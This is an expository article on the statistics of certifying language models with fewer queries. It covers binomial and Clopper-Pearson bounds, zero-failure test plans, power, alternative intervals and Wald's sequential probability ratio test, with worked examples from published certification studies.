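# Sequential and adaptive sampling for certifying language models with fewer queries

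## What a statistical certificate states and what a query costs

A statistical certificate for a language model is a guarantee, based on random testing, that the model fails on no more than a stated share of the prompts that a specified source produces. Unlike a benchmark score, which covers a fixed list of questions, a certificate covers the whole source, including prompts nobody has tried, and quantifies the risk that the guarantee is wrong. Every trial requires calling the model and judging its answer. If the sample size is fixed in advance, the number of trials grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate the tester wants to rule out, so showing that a model fails less than once in 1,000 prompts takes about ten times as many trials as showing that it fails less than once in 100. Two methods, both decades older than language models, aim to reduce that number. In sequential sampling,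 the tester looks at results as they arrive and stops once there is enough evidence. In adaptive sampling, the tester focuses on prompts that are likely to cause failures.

### The parts of a certificate

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such tests. In one driving test, a simulator renders street scenes in heavy rain, always with the road clear enough for a right turn. Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that accepts images as well as text, has to say whether a right turn is possible in each scene. The correct answer is always yes, and the model gave it in 6% of 200 scenes.

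Every certificate has the same parts as this test. The *prompt distribution* is a rule for generating prompts at random, here the scene generator plus the question. The tester draws each prompt independently of the others. A *judge* marks each answer as pass or fail. In the driving test, the judge is a few lines of code that compare the answer with the known correct one; elsewhere it may be a classifier, another language model or a person. A *query* is one call to the model plus the judgement of its answer. The *failure probability* p is the chance that the model's answer to a newly drawn prompt fails.

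The tester can't observe p directly and has to estimate a range for it from a count, here 12 passes in 200 queries. The usual method is the Clopper-Pearson interval, a conservative calculation for pass-or-fail data. For the right turn in the rain, it gave a 95% confidence interval of [0.03, 0.10] for the probability of a correct answer, which puts p between 0.90 and 0.97.

Two further numbers are the tester's choice. The *threshold* p0 is the highest failure probability that the tester will accept. The *false-certification probability* δ is the largest allowed chance of issuing a certificate when p is in fact above p0, and 1 − δ is the confidence. The certificate then comes down to one sentence:

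> The procedure certifies that model M has a failure probability p of at most p0 on prompts from distribution D, with answers marked by judge J. If a model's p is above p0, the procedure certifies it with probability at most δ.

Changing D can completely change the result. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models treat men and women differently in otherwise identical prompts. With random tokens in front of the prompts, Mistral-7B's interval for the probability of an unbiased response averaged 0.92 to 1.0. For the same model and prompts, the interval averaged 0.22 to 0.42 when the random tokens were replaced with mixtures of known jailbreaks (texts written to get round a model's safety training). Both results are correct because each applies to a different D. The result also depends on the judge. The paper used an automatic classifier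 that agreed with human annotators in 76% of cases, so p is the failure rate as measured by that classifier.

The draws also have to be independent and come from the same distribution. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary and colleagues require that every external tool in a test keep no memory between runs and never change its behaviour. A judge that carries over its conversation from one answer to the next breaks this rule, as does a cache that returns stored responses or a provider who updates the model during the test.

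### Two ways to be wrong

A tester can err by certifying a model whose p is above p0 or by refusing one whose p is below it. The number δ limits only the first error, false certification. The test's *power* is the chance that it avoids the second error by certifying a model that meets the threshold.

The δ requirement alone is very easy to satisfy. A tester who issues certificates at random with probability 0.05, without ever querying the model, has a false-certification probability of exactly 0.05. This procedure is useless because it also certifies good models only 5% of the time. A claim that a method saves queries therefore means little without its power and the true failure rate at which it has that power. No method has much power when the true failure rate p is just below the threshold p0. The probability of certification changes smoothly with p, so a model slightly better than p0 is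 hardly more likely to be certified than one slightly worse, and both probabilities are at most about δ.

At failure rates further below p0, the design of the test starts to matter. Suppose a tester sets p0 at 7%, makes 50 queries, and certifies only if all 50 pass. A model that fails on 1% of prompts has one-seventh of the allowed failure rate, but the tester will still refuse it about 40% of the time, because the chance of 50 passes in a row is 0.99 to the power 50, or roughly 0.6.

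A 95% confidence level limits how often the procedure certifies a model that should fail. It is not the probability that a certified model is fine. If 90 of 100 tested models are just above the threshold and the other 10 are far enough below it to pass 90% of the time, a tester using δ = 0.05 can expect to issue four or five false certificates and nine true ones. About a third of the certificates would then be wrong. How much to trust one certificate therefore also depends on what sort of models people submit.

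### Deciding, estimating and ranking

People run these tests for different purposes, and the purposes differ enormously in the number of queries they need. Take two models that fail on 2% and 3% of prompts. If the tester only wants to decide whether each is below a threshold of 10%, then 89 queries per model are enough: a rule that allows up to four failures keeps δ just under 0.05 and certifies the worse of the two 87% of the time. To estimate the 3% rate to within one percentage point either way takes about 1,100 queries. To rank the two, with an 80% chance of detecting that they differ at all, takes about 3,800 queries per model if each model gets its own prompts. (Giving both models the same prompts can reduce this, since only the prompts on which they disagree bear on the ranking.)

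The number of queries needed for a decision depends on the distance between p and p0. For an estimate, it depends on the interval width the tester wants, and halving the width takes four times as many queries. For a ranking, it depends on the gap between the models, which may be tiny even when both are clearly safe or both are clearly unsafe.

The purpose of the bias certificates changed between versions of *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024). The first version used them to decide whether the rate of biased responses was below or above 10%. It drew between 50 and 200 samples, recomputing the Clopper-Pearson interval along the way. Sampling stopped when the whole interval lay below 9% (certified unbiased) or above 11% (certified biased). If neither had happened by 200 samples, the result was inconclusive. If none of the first 50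 responses is biased, the upper end of the interval is about 7% and testing can stop, but a single biased response raises it to nearly 11%, so testing continues.

How often certification ends inconclusive depends heavily on the distance from the threshold. For GPT-4 with random prefixes, on 250 sets of prompts about professions, only 0.8% of cases were inconclusive, compared with 44% for jailbreak mixtures. The average interval for jailbreak mixtures ran from 5% to 16%, which includes the threshold.

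This was already a sequential procedure, and it has a flaw common in homemade stopping rules. A 95% Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees its coverage only for a sample size chosen beforehand. Recomputing it repeatedly and stopping the first time it looks good raises the chance of stopping on a lucky result. The paper describes no correction for this. The one-point margin around the threshold absorbs some of the excess error, and the true error rate may well have stayed near 5%, but the method doesn't guarantee it. The revised version dropped the threshold and the stopping rule and reported plain intervals from 50 samples, which are valid estimates.

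Much of the later work by the same group at the University of Illinois is meant to rank models. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, bound the probability that a model gives a catastrophic answer, such as instructions for making a toxin, at some point in a random conversation. They found certified lower bounds as high as 70% for the worst model. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Premier ranked as the safest models, while Mistral-Large and DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the riskiest. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2026), in *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, ranked models by their certified chance of correctly answering prompts generated from networks of medical and general facts.

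### Why testers treat the model as a black box

Small neural networks can be certified without sampling. White-box verification uses a network's weights to prove that no input in a given region produces a bad output. *Lumos*, by Chaudhary and colleagues, gives several reasons why this fails for language models. The methods do not scale to networks of this size, and their bounds become too loose to be informative. They also need the weights, which the makers of closed models do not release, and each new architecture would need its own verifier.

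Another problem is that white-box verification traditionally aims to show that no failures exist, but a language model has so many possible inputs that at least one nearly always exists. It is more useful to measure how often the model fails, and sampling can do this with only the ability to send prompts and read answers.

White-box methods can still be combined with sampling. *BEAVER* (2025), a verifier built by Suresh and colleagues, computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability of an acceptable answer to a single prompt, across all the answers the model could generate. The prompts are still drawn at random, so the guarantee over the prompt distribution remains statistical. *Lumos* uses this verifier in an experiment on whether models leak private email addresses. With 50 prompts per test, the bounds on the probability of *not* leaking averaged [0.52, 0.76] for Qwen-3 (4B),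 while ordinary sampling of one answer per prompt gave [0.94, 0.99]. The results differ because sampling measured the model under its default decoding settings, which determine how it picks each next word, while the verifier counted every possible generation. A certificate should therefore specify the decoding settings along with the prompts.

### Sample sizes in current practice

*Lumos* aims to gather the existing certificates into one language, so it gives a fair picture of current practice. The opening line of a Lumos program sets δ, the number of samples and the statistical method. The system then runs the test that many times and passes the full list of results to the chosen method. Chaudhary and colleagues name three methods: Clopper-Pearson for pass-or-fail results, Hoeffding's inequality, and the empirical Bernstein bound, which suits scores between 0 and 1 and which they used with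 the verifier's output. All three use a sample size fixed in advance, so none is adaptive, and the opening line has no place for a stopping rule.

The driving tests used 200 samples each. The program that re-expresses the bias test is set to use 1,000, compared with 50 in the revised bias paper. The sample size limits how low a failure rate a certificate can establish, even for a flawless model. If every answer passes, a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval still allows a failure probability of 7% after 50 samples, 1.8% after 200 and 0.37% after 1,000. Current certificates are therefore good for detecting models that fail often, but provide only weak evidence that a model fails rarely.

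A fixed sample also wastes queries on easy cases. Suppose someone had wanted to know only whether Qwen2-VL fails on fewer than 10% of right turns in the rain. At a failure rate of 94%, the first three answers would most likely all have been wrong, and a model that meets the threshold has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting its first three answers wrong. The other 197 queries made the estimate more precise but were of almost no use for the decision.

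### What a query costs

When Chaudhary and colleagues profiled Lumos, calls to the target model took 99% of the total computation time. A certification method can therefore do much more statistical calculation and still run faster overall if it saves even a few percent of the queries.

One pass-or-fail observation often takes more than one query. The bias test compares the answers to two prompts, so a certificate based on 50 observations takes 100 calls to the model. Covering 298 sets of prompts with two kinds of prefix, as Chaudhary and colleagues did for closed models, takes 59,600 calls per model. At their reported one to two minutes per certificate, that takes 10 to 20 hours. With 1,000 observations per certificate, it would take 1.2 million calls. Testing conversations costs even more. In a three-turn test, the model answers three times, processing the whole conversation so far each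 time, and the judge checks each answer. If an observation takes k calls at a price of c each, and judging it costs g, then n observations cost n × (kc + g).

Either c or g can be the larger cost. Grading by string comparison is free, but human grading costs money. To check their automatic judge in 2024, Chaudhary and colleagues had three crowdworkers label each of 490 pairs of answers and paid each participant $0.50. Human grading is cheapest for short texts like these, which need no expertise. When an agent works for hours on a task, both the run and an expert's reading of the transcript are expensive. If together they cost $10, an illustrative figure, 200 observations would cost $2,000, and the roughly 3,000 runs without a failure needed to certify a failure rate below one in 1,000 at 95% confidence would cost $30,000.

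A test that uses fewer queries can cost less but take longer. A tester with a fixed sample can send all 200 prompts at once, while one who decides after every answer whether to continue has to wait for each answer. Sending the prompts in batches shortens the wait but uses a few queries beyond the point where the test could have stopped.

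## How many queries a fixed-sample binomial bound needs

A tester who sends all the prompts at once has to decide beforehand how many to send. That number follows from the binomial distribution alone, and it is the baseline for judging whether another method saves queries.

### From the binomial tail to an upper bound

Suppose a model fails on X of n independent queries. If its failure probability is p, the chance of x failures or fewer is

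> P(X ≤ x; p) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed over i from 0 to x,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i queries out of n. The sum falls as p rises, since a worse model is less likely to fail so rarely. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper bound, U, is the value of p at which the sum has fallen to δ. For two failures in 500 queries and δ = 0.05, U is about 1.25%. A model with a higher failure probability than that would do this well less than 5% of the time.

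To prove that the bound holds, suppose a model's true failure probability is p. U falls below p only if the observed count x is so low that P(X ≤ x; p) is less than δ. Call the largest such count x*. The bound is then wrong exactly when X is at most x*, which has probability below δ by the definition of x*. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives the corresponding proof for a lower bound on how often an AI agent succeeds. The argument works for every n and every p, with no large-sample approximation. The bound is conservative, though, because counts are whole numbers, so the true error probability is usually somewhat below δ.

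To issue a certificate, the tester only needs to know whether U is at most p0. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that this is the same as checking whether P(X ≤ x; p0) is at most δ. A test plan therefore consists of just the number of queries, n, and the largest number of failures, c, for which P(X ≤ c; p0) is at most δ. The tester certifies if X is at most c.

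### Runs without a failure

The cheapest plan is the zero-failure plan, with c = 0. The sum then has a single term, (1 − p0)^n, which is the chance that a model exactly at the threshold passes every query. The tester can certify if (1 − p0)^n ≤ δ, which gives

> n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p0).

| Threshold p0 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 10^-3 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
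| 10^-4 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |
| 10^-5 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 690,773 |
| 10^-6 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 6,907,752 |

For small p0, ln(1 − p0) is almost exactly −p0, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996, so the number of queries needed at 95% confidence is about 3/p0. Equivalently, n queries without a failure put the failure probability below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 becomes 4.6 at 99% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence therefore multiplies the queries by only 2.3, while a threshold ten times lower multiplies them by ten. No valid method that always certifies a run without failures can use fewer queries at the same confidence and threshold.

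A plan that uses the minimum number of queries has almost no margin. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tests models on inputs of 262,140 tokens, each containing about 43,700 events, and counts an input as a pass only if the model reads every event correctly. If all 299 of 299 inputs pass, the lower bound on the pass rate is 0.990031, only 0.000031 above 0.99. One failure lowers the bound to 0.984.

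*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same formula to eight public test suites, most of them sets of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed for a 1% threshold, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%, and the largest has 2,100. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of giving none on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, one of the best-known suites. A run on AdvBench with no harmful answers supports an upper bound of 0.57% on the model's rate of harmful answers.

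Even that assumes 520 independent draws, but test suites often contain families of prompts written from one template. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 2,995 prompts carry about as much information as 880 independent ones. The correction is a rough guide, and Kaur advises against putting the reduced number into the Clopper-Pearson formula.

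Asking the same prompt several times doesn't help either. Kaur cites Anthropic's Claude 2 model card, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all. The 4 in 328 gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts with such a response. The share of responses judged more harmful is a different quantity, and no one can calculate it from the published figures.

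### What raises the number

A plan that tolerates failures needs considerably more queries. At p0 = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, certification takes 2,995 queries if no failures are allowed, 4,742 if up to one is allowed and 6,294 if up to two are. At p0 = 0.01, the numbers are 299, 473 and 628. *Learning to Read Events* also includes a sample of 473 inputs, sized to tolerate one failure, which raises the text the model has to process from 78 million tokens to 124 million.

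Switching between these plans midway has the same flaw as ad hoc stopping rules. Someone who plans for 2,995 queries with no failures, sees one failure and then continues to 4,742 queries has had two chances to certify, so a model at the threshold is certified 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Two-sided intervals waste queries when the only question is whether p is below p0. They split δ between the two ends, leaving 0.025 for the upper end, which raises the number of clean queries needed by 23%, from 2,995 to 3,688. Much published work uses two-sided intervals by default, including the language-model certificates from the University of Illinois.

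Testers often want to certify several properties at once, for example that a model neither leaks private data nor gives dangerous medical advice. If they certify each at δ = 0.05, the chance of at least one false certificate can be much higher than 5%. The usual remedy is to test each of the m properties at δ/m. The chance that any of m errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances (the *union bound*), so this keeps the total within δ. The number of clean queries becomes roughly ln(m/δ)/p0, which grows slowly with m. At p0 = 0.001 it is 5,296 for ten properties and 7,598 for a hundred. If all hundred properties concern the same prompts, the tester can judge one set of 7,598 answers against all of them, and only the amount of judging increases. If every property has its own prompt distribution, the tester needs 759,800 queries in total.

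Priye and colleagues found the same slow growth for plans that allow failures. They study systems that answer only when they seem reliable enough, and they certify the error rate separately for each group of cases, such as each software tool or patient group. If the true error rate is 5% and the threshold is 10%, an 80% chance of certifying any given group requires 179 examples for one group, 287 per group for five groups, 450 per group for fifty and 600 per group for five hundred.

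### How often good models fail the test

The zero-failure plan has the fewest queries because it is harsh on good models. The power of a fixed plan is easy to calculate: it is P(X ≤ c; p), the same sum as before with the model's true failure probability in place of p0. Priye and colleagues checked this formula against simulations in 432 settings and found an average difference of 0.0007. For a threshold of 0.001 and δ = 0.05, it gives:

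| Failures allowed | Queries | Power at p = p0/2 | Power at p = p0/5 | Power at p = p0/10 | Power at p = p0/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 55% | 74% | 97% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 75% | 92% | over 99% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 87% | 97% | over 99% |
| 12 | about 19,440 | 82% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

With 2,995 queries and no failures allowed, a tester fails to certify a model 26% of the time if its failure rate is a tenth of the threshold, and 78% of the time if its rate is half the threshold. The 2,995 queries in the earlier table are therefore a realistic budget only for a model that almost never fails. Allowing one failure raises the power, or the chance of certifying the model, above 90% when the failure rate is a tenth of the threshold. When the rate is half the threshold, the tester needs more than six times the minimum number of queries to reach 80% power.

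The number of examples required grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between p and p0 as p approaches the threshold. In the example with fifty groups, Priye and colleagues raised the true error rate from 5% to 9%, which shrank the gap to the 10% threshold from five percentage points to one. The requirement rose from 450 examples per group to 13,407. Having fifty groups instead of one raises this requirement much less.

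Few evaluations plan for statistical power. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none came with a limit, stated in advance, on how large a difference would still count as equal. Singh's own comparison of two compressed versions of one model used 1,000 mathematics questions. It would have needed 2,730 to have an 80% chance of certifying that their scores are within two percentage points of each other, even if the true difference was zero.

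### Bounds that are looser than necessary

Hoeffding's inequality, another fixed-sample bound, requires far more queries than Clopper-Pearson at low failure rates. It gives the upper bound X/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). If a run has no failures, this bound falls below p0 once n reaches ln(1/δ)/(2 × p0²). That is 14,979 queries for a 1% threshold and about 1.5 million for 0.1%. Clopper-Pearson needs about 50 times fewer queries at 1% and 500 times fewer at 0.1%.

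Hoeffding's inequality is loose at low failure rates because it allows for the most random variation possible. Pass-or-fail results vary most when the failure rate is 50% and hardly at all when it is near zero. For this reason, *Understanding Understanding* (2024), which proposes tests of whether a system understands a subject, uses the Chernoff bound instead. In its sharpest form, the Chernoff bound on the probability of a run with no failures is (1 − p0)^n, which is the exact probability when the failure rate is p0.

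The *empirical Bernstein* bound uses a variance estimated from the data, which helps, but it adds a term for the uncertainty of that estimate. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses a version in which this term is 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)). The term remains even if every result is a pass, so certifying a failure rate of at most 0.1% at δ = 0.05 takes about 8,600 queries with no failures. At the same δ, this version is looser than the matching Hoeffding bound for any data set of 42 or fewer samples. Both bounds work for scores between 0 and 1, but for pass-or-fail results there is no reason to use either.

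*What Are the Odds?* (2024), a paper on checking randomised systems by simulation, shows that one published method is equivalent to computing a Clopper-Pearson interval at δ/n instead of δ. With no observed failures and a threshold of 0.1%, this roughly quadruples the number of queries needed.

### Bounds that are too optimistic

The most common error bars in language-model evaluation come from the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The 95% interval is r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed failure rate and n is the number of queries. If no query fails, the interval has zero width, so a tester who took it literally could certify any threshold after a single passed query.

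Intervals based on the central limit theorem also go wrong in less extreme cases. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations with known true accuracies. They drew 100 accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained it only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse at smaller sizes. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed data, also fell short.

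These averages overstate how well the method works for certificates, because few of the simulated models had failure rates near zero. If a model fails once in 1,000 prompts, 37% of 1,000-query tests will have no failures and give an interval from 0 to 0. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements and prefer both to Clopper-Pearson, which they consider too wide. One is the Wilson interval, which also uses a bell curve but with the variation expected at each candidate rate instead of the observed one. The other is a Bayesian interval that starts by assuming all accuracies are equally likely. This is good advice for error bars on a benchmark score, but the Wilson interval is a poor choice for a certificate. Its one-sided version certifies a 0.1% threshold after 2,703 clean queries, compared with 2,995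 for Clopper-Pearson, but a model exactly at the threshold passes all 2,703 queries 6.7% of the time. The 10% saving comes entirely from exceeding δ. The one-sided Bayesian version needs 2,994 clean queries, one fewer than Clopper-Pearson.

Thulin's *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) treats this as a trade-off between coverage and sample size. Intervals that meet their confidence level for every value of p need a larger sample than intervals that fall short for some values. A certificate that guarantees a maximum δ requires the first kind.

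### Randomizing the bound

One way to make the Clopper-Pearson bound less conservative keeps the guarantee intact. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, describes a version that adds a random number W, drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Where the plain method requires P(X ≤ x; p0) ≤ δ, the randomized one requires

> P(X < x; p0) + W × P(X = x; p0) ≤ δ.

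This smooths out the jumps between whole-number counts, so a model exactly at the threshold now gets a certificate with probability exactly δ. Voráček also proves that the interval is optimal, meaning that no other valid interval is more likely to exclude a wrong value on the side the tester wants to rule out.

His smallest example has two samples and δ = 0.05. Even if both are successes, the plain lower bound on the success probability is 0.224, so the interval always contains a true value of 0.5. The randomized version excludes 0.5 if both samples are successes (probability 0.25) and W is at most 0.2. Both conditions hold 5% of the time.

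Randomization helps more when n is poorly chosen. With 2,995 queries and a threshold of 0.001, the plain method already uses 4.996 of the 5 percentage points of error allowed, so the randomized version can certify only about one in 4,000 results with one failure. With 4,000 queries, which is more than the plain method needs to certify with no failures but too few to certify with one, the randomized version certifies 43% of results with one failure. This raises the power from 67% to 79% for a model whose failure rate is a tenth of the threshold. After only 1,000 queries with no failures, the randomized version certifies 14% of the time, while the plain method never can.

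The drawback is that two testers with identical data can reach opposite verdicts, and a developer could keep drawing W until it comes out small unless someone else controls the draw. A tester who picks n from the table of plans gets nearly the same benefit without these problems.

### A study in which no model reached 10%

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) shows how these query requirements combine in practice. The study covers eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions). Each model states a confidence along with its answer. If the confidence is above a cut-off, the system gives the answer, and otherwise it passes the question to a human. The certificate concerns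 the error rate among the answers the system gives.

Shen had 200 questions per test to choose the cut-off and certify it. The procedure tries every confidence level that occurs in the data and takes the lowest that passes, so it needs a union bound over all of them. Of the 22 combinations of model and test, three received a certificate at a permitted error rate of 20%, and none did at 10%.

The models averaged about 20 distinct confidence levels, and dividing a δ of 0.05 among them leaves 0.0025 for each. At that level and a threshold of 10%, the tester can allow at most 8 errors in 200 questions, compared with 12 without this division. A stricter cut-off that keeps fewer questions would still need at least 57, even with no errors. The models' stated confidence was also a weak guide to which answers were right.

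The strongest combination, Qwen2.5-14B on the science questions, answered 99.8% of the separate test questions at its 20% cut-off and got 8.1% of them wrong. A model with that error rate would make about 16 errors in 200 questions, twice the number allowed. It would need roughly 3,200 questions to have an 80% chance of being certified at 10%.

Shen regards refusal as useful information because it returns the decision to a human. That is fair for the weaker models, several of which got more than half the questions wrong. For Qwen2.5-14B, the refusal mostly reflects the small sample. If the 1,271 test questions are treated as a fixed sample for this one model and cut-off, its error rate is below about 9.5% at 95% confidence. But choosing it afterwards as the best of the 22 combinations would require another union-bound correction, which raises the bound back above 10%.

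## The sequential probability ratio test

Fixed samples waste effort on easy cases. By 1929, quality inspectors could reduce this waste with Dodge and Romig's double sampling, in which the inspector draws a second sample from a batch of goods only if the first is equivocal. The encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* describes this method as a precursor of the modern theory. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, went further with the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which can stop after any observation.

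### The test step by step

The tester starts by stating two failure rates. One is the threshold p0. The other is a lower rate, p1, at which a model clearly deserves its certificate. After each query, the tester updates the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the results so far for a model that fails at rate p1, divided by their probability for a model that fails at rate p0. A pass multiplies the ratio by (1 − p1)/(1 − p0), which is slightly above 1. A failure multiplies it by p1/p0, which is well below 1. It is easier to work with logarithms, so that each query adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

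> S = passes × ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)) − failures × ln(p0/p1).

The tester also chooses δ and β, where β is the acceptable chance of refusing a model whose failure rate is p1, so the power at p1 is 1 − β. Using Wald's boundaries, the tester certifies as soon as S reaches ln((1 − β)/δ), refuses as soon as S falls to ln(β/(1 − δ)), and otherwise sends another query.

With a threshold of 0.01, a good rate of 0.002 and 5% for both errors, the boundaries are ln 19 = 2.944 and −2.944. Each pass adds 0.00805 to the log-likelihood ratio, and each failure subtracts 1.609. A model that never fails is certified after 366 queries. Each failure along the way adds about 200 queries, because that many passes are needed to offset it. Two failures within the first 36 queries are enough for a refusal.

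The choice of p1 determines how much a failure counts against the model. If p1 = 0, a single failure reduces the likelihood ratio to zero and ends the test. A run of passes reaches the boundary of 1/δ after 299 queries, so this version is exactly the zero-failure plan. With the same boundary, p1 = 0.001 requires 332 queries if none fail, and each failure adds about 254. Raising p1 to 0.005 increases the requirement without failures to 595 queries but reduces the number added per failure to about 138. A tester who expects a nearly flawless model should therefore choose a low p1, and one who expects a few failures should choose a higher one.

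### Why the error rates hold, and where they slip

To prove the error bound, suppose the tester certifies a model when the likelihood ratio reaches B. Any sequence of answers that ends in a certificate is then at least B times as probable for a model at p1 as for a model at p0. Summing the probabilities of these sequences shows that the chance of certifying the model at p1 is at least B times the chance of certifying the model at p0. The first chance can't be more than 1, so the second is at most 1/B. The lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) give this argument and the corresponding one for refusals.

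The guarantee also covers models with failure rates above p0. In the example, a pass multiplies the ratio by 1.0081 and a failure multiplies it by 0.2. If the model fails 1% of the time, the average multiplier is exactly 1. If it fails more often, the average is below 1, so the ratio tends to shrink and is even less likely to reach B.

Wald's formulas for the boundaries are approximate because they assume that the ratio lands exactly on a boundary when the test stops. It usually jumps past the boundary, which statisticians call *overshoot*. In the example, a pass raises the ratio by less than 1%, so there is almost no overshoot at the upper boundary. A failure divides the ratio by five, so the test often ends well below the lower one. Adding up the probabilities of all possible runs gives the true error rates. The test refuses a good model 2.9% of the time, less than the planned 5%, but certifies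 a model at the threshold 5.1% of the time, slightly more than δ allows.

*Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) points out that Wald's boundaries guarantee only that the two error rates sum to at most δ + β. Either rate can exceed its own limit, yet two R packages use these boundaries. Certifying at a ratio of 1/δ and refusing at β keeps each error rate within its limit. In the example, this moves the upper boundary from 19 to 20, and a clean run takes only seven more queries, 373 instead of 366.

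Fischer and Ramdas also recover some of the evidence lost to overshoot. Before each observation, their method caps the ratio at the boundary, then enlarges the next multiplier as much as possible without raising the average above 1 for a model at p0. The resulting test never stops later than the one with boundaries 1/δ and β, and in their simulations it also needed fewer samples than Wald's approximate version. A tester certifying a low failure rate gains little from this at the upper boundary, because the overshoot there is below 1%.

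### How many queries the test takes on average

The length of a run is random, but Wald showed that the average of S at the end equals the average number of queries times the average change in S per query. For a model at 0.002, the average change is 0.998 × 0.00805 − 0.002 × 1.609, or about 0.0048 per query. The run ends near 2.944 with probability 0.95 and near −2.944 with probability 0.05, so S averages about 2.65 at the end. Dividing 2.65 by 0.0048 gives an average of about 550 queries.

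A fixed plan with the same two error rates takes about 915 queries and allows up to four failures. That comparison overstates the SPRT's savings, however, because a fixed plan can stop at the fifth failure. Stopping there, which statisticians call *curtailment*, changes no verdicts and requires no correction. For the zero-failure plan, Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Average sample number* gives the average length as (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p. With n = 299, this is 225 queries for a model that fails 0.2% of the time, 95 at 1% and 20 at 5%.

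The table compares the SPRT, using Wald's boundaries, with the curtailed version of the 915-query plan.

| True failure rate | Chance that the SPRT certifies | SPRT average, Wald's formula | SPRT average, exact | Curtailed fixed plan, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 97% | 550 | about 570 | about 910 |
| 0.5% | 54% | 670 | about 800 | about 780 |
| 1% | 5% | 326 | about 400 | about 490 |
| 5% | almost 0 | 40 | 49 | 100 |

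Wald's formula underestimates the expected number of queries everywhere because it ignores overshoot. By exact calculation, the test saves 37% of queries on good models and about half on very bad ones. On a model at the threshold, it saves about 57% compared with the full 915 queries but only 19% compared with the curtailed plan. It saves nothing on a model halfway between a good one and one at the threshold.

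The SPRT reduces the number of queries by a constant factor, but that number still grows in inverse proportion to the threshold. With p0 = 0.001 and p1 = 0.0002, an SPRT run with no failures takes about 3,680 queries and a fixed plan takes about 9,150, both ten times as many as before.

Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, worked out how large this factor can be. They replaced the running total S with a Brownian motion, a continuous random path that approximates a sum of many small steps and never overshoots. If both errors have the same limit, the SPRT saves at least 36% and at most 75% of the fixed sample on average. The saving grows as the tester demands more certainty, but slowly:

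| Limit on each error | Average saving |
|---|---|
| 20% | 41% |
| 10% | 46% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 1% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 64% |

A 70% saving requires an error limit of about 2 in 10 million, so a tester will never reach the theoretical maximum of 75% in practice.

Certificates often call for unequal error limits, since a false certificate is usually worse than a refusal. For this case, Doerks and colleagues proved that the saving has no guaranteed minimum at whichever of the two rates takes longer to test. It can shrink to almost nothing when the limits are extremely small and very unequal. With the more ordinary settings of δ = 0.1% and a power of 80%, their formulas give a saving of 35% for models at the good rate and 79% for models at the threshold. With a strict δ, the SPRT therefore rejects bad models faster than it certifies good ones.

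### The optimality theorem and its scope

Wald suspected that no test could do better, and three years after his paper, Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved it in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. If another test of the same two hypotheses has error probabilities no larger than the SPRT's at both p0 and p1, it needs at least as many observations on average at both.

The theorem shows that, at fixed error rates, the SPRT needs the fewest queries on average both to accept good models and to reject bad ones. A tester therefore cannot reject bad models faster by taking longer over good ones. The result covers every possible stopping rule, and it needs no assumption about which prompts cause failures because it considers only independent passes and failures.

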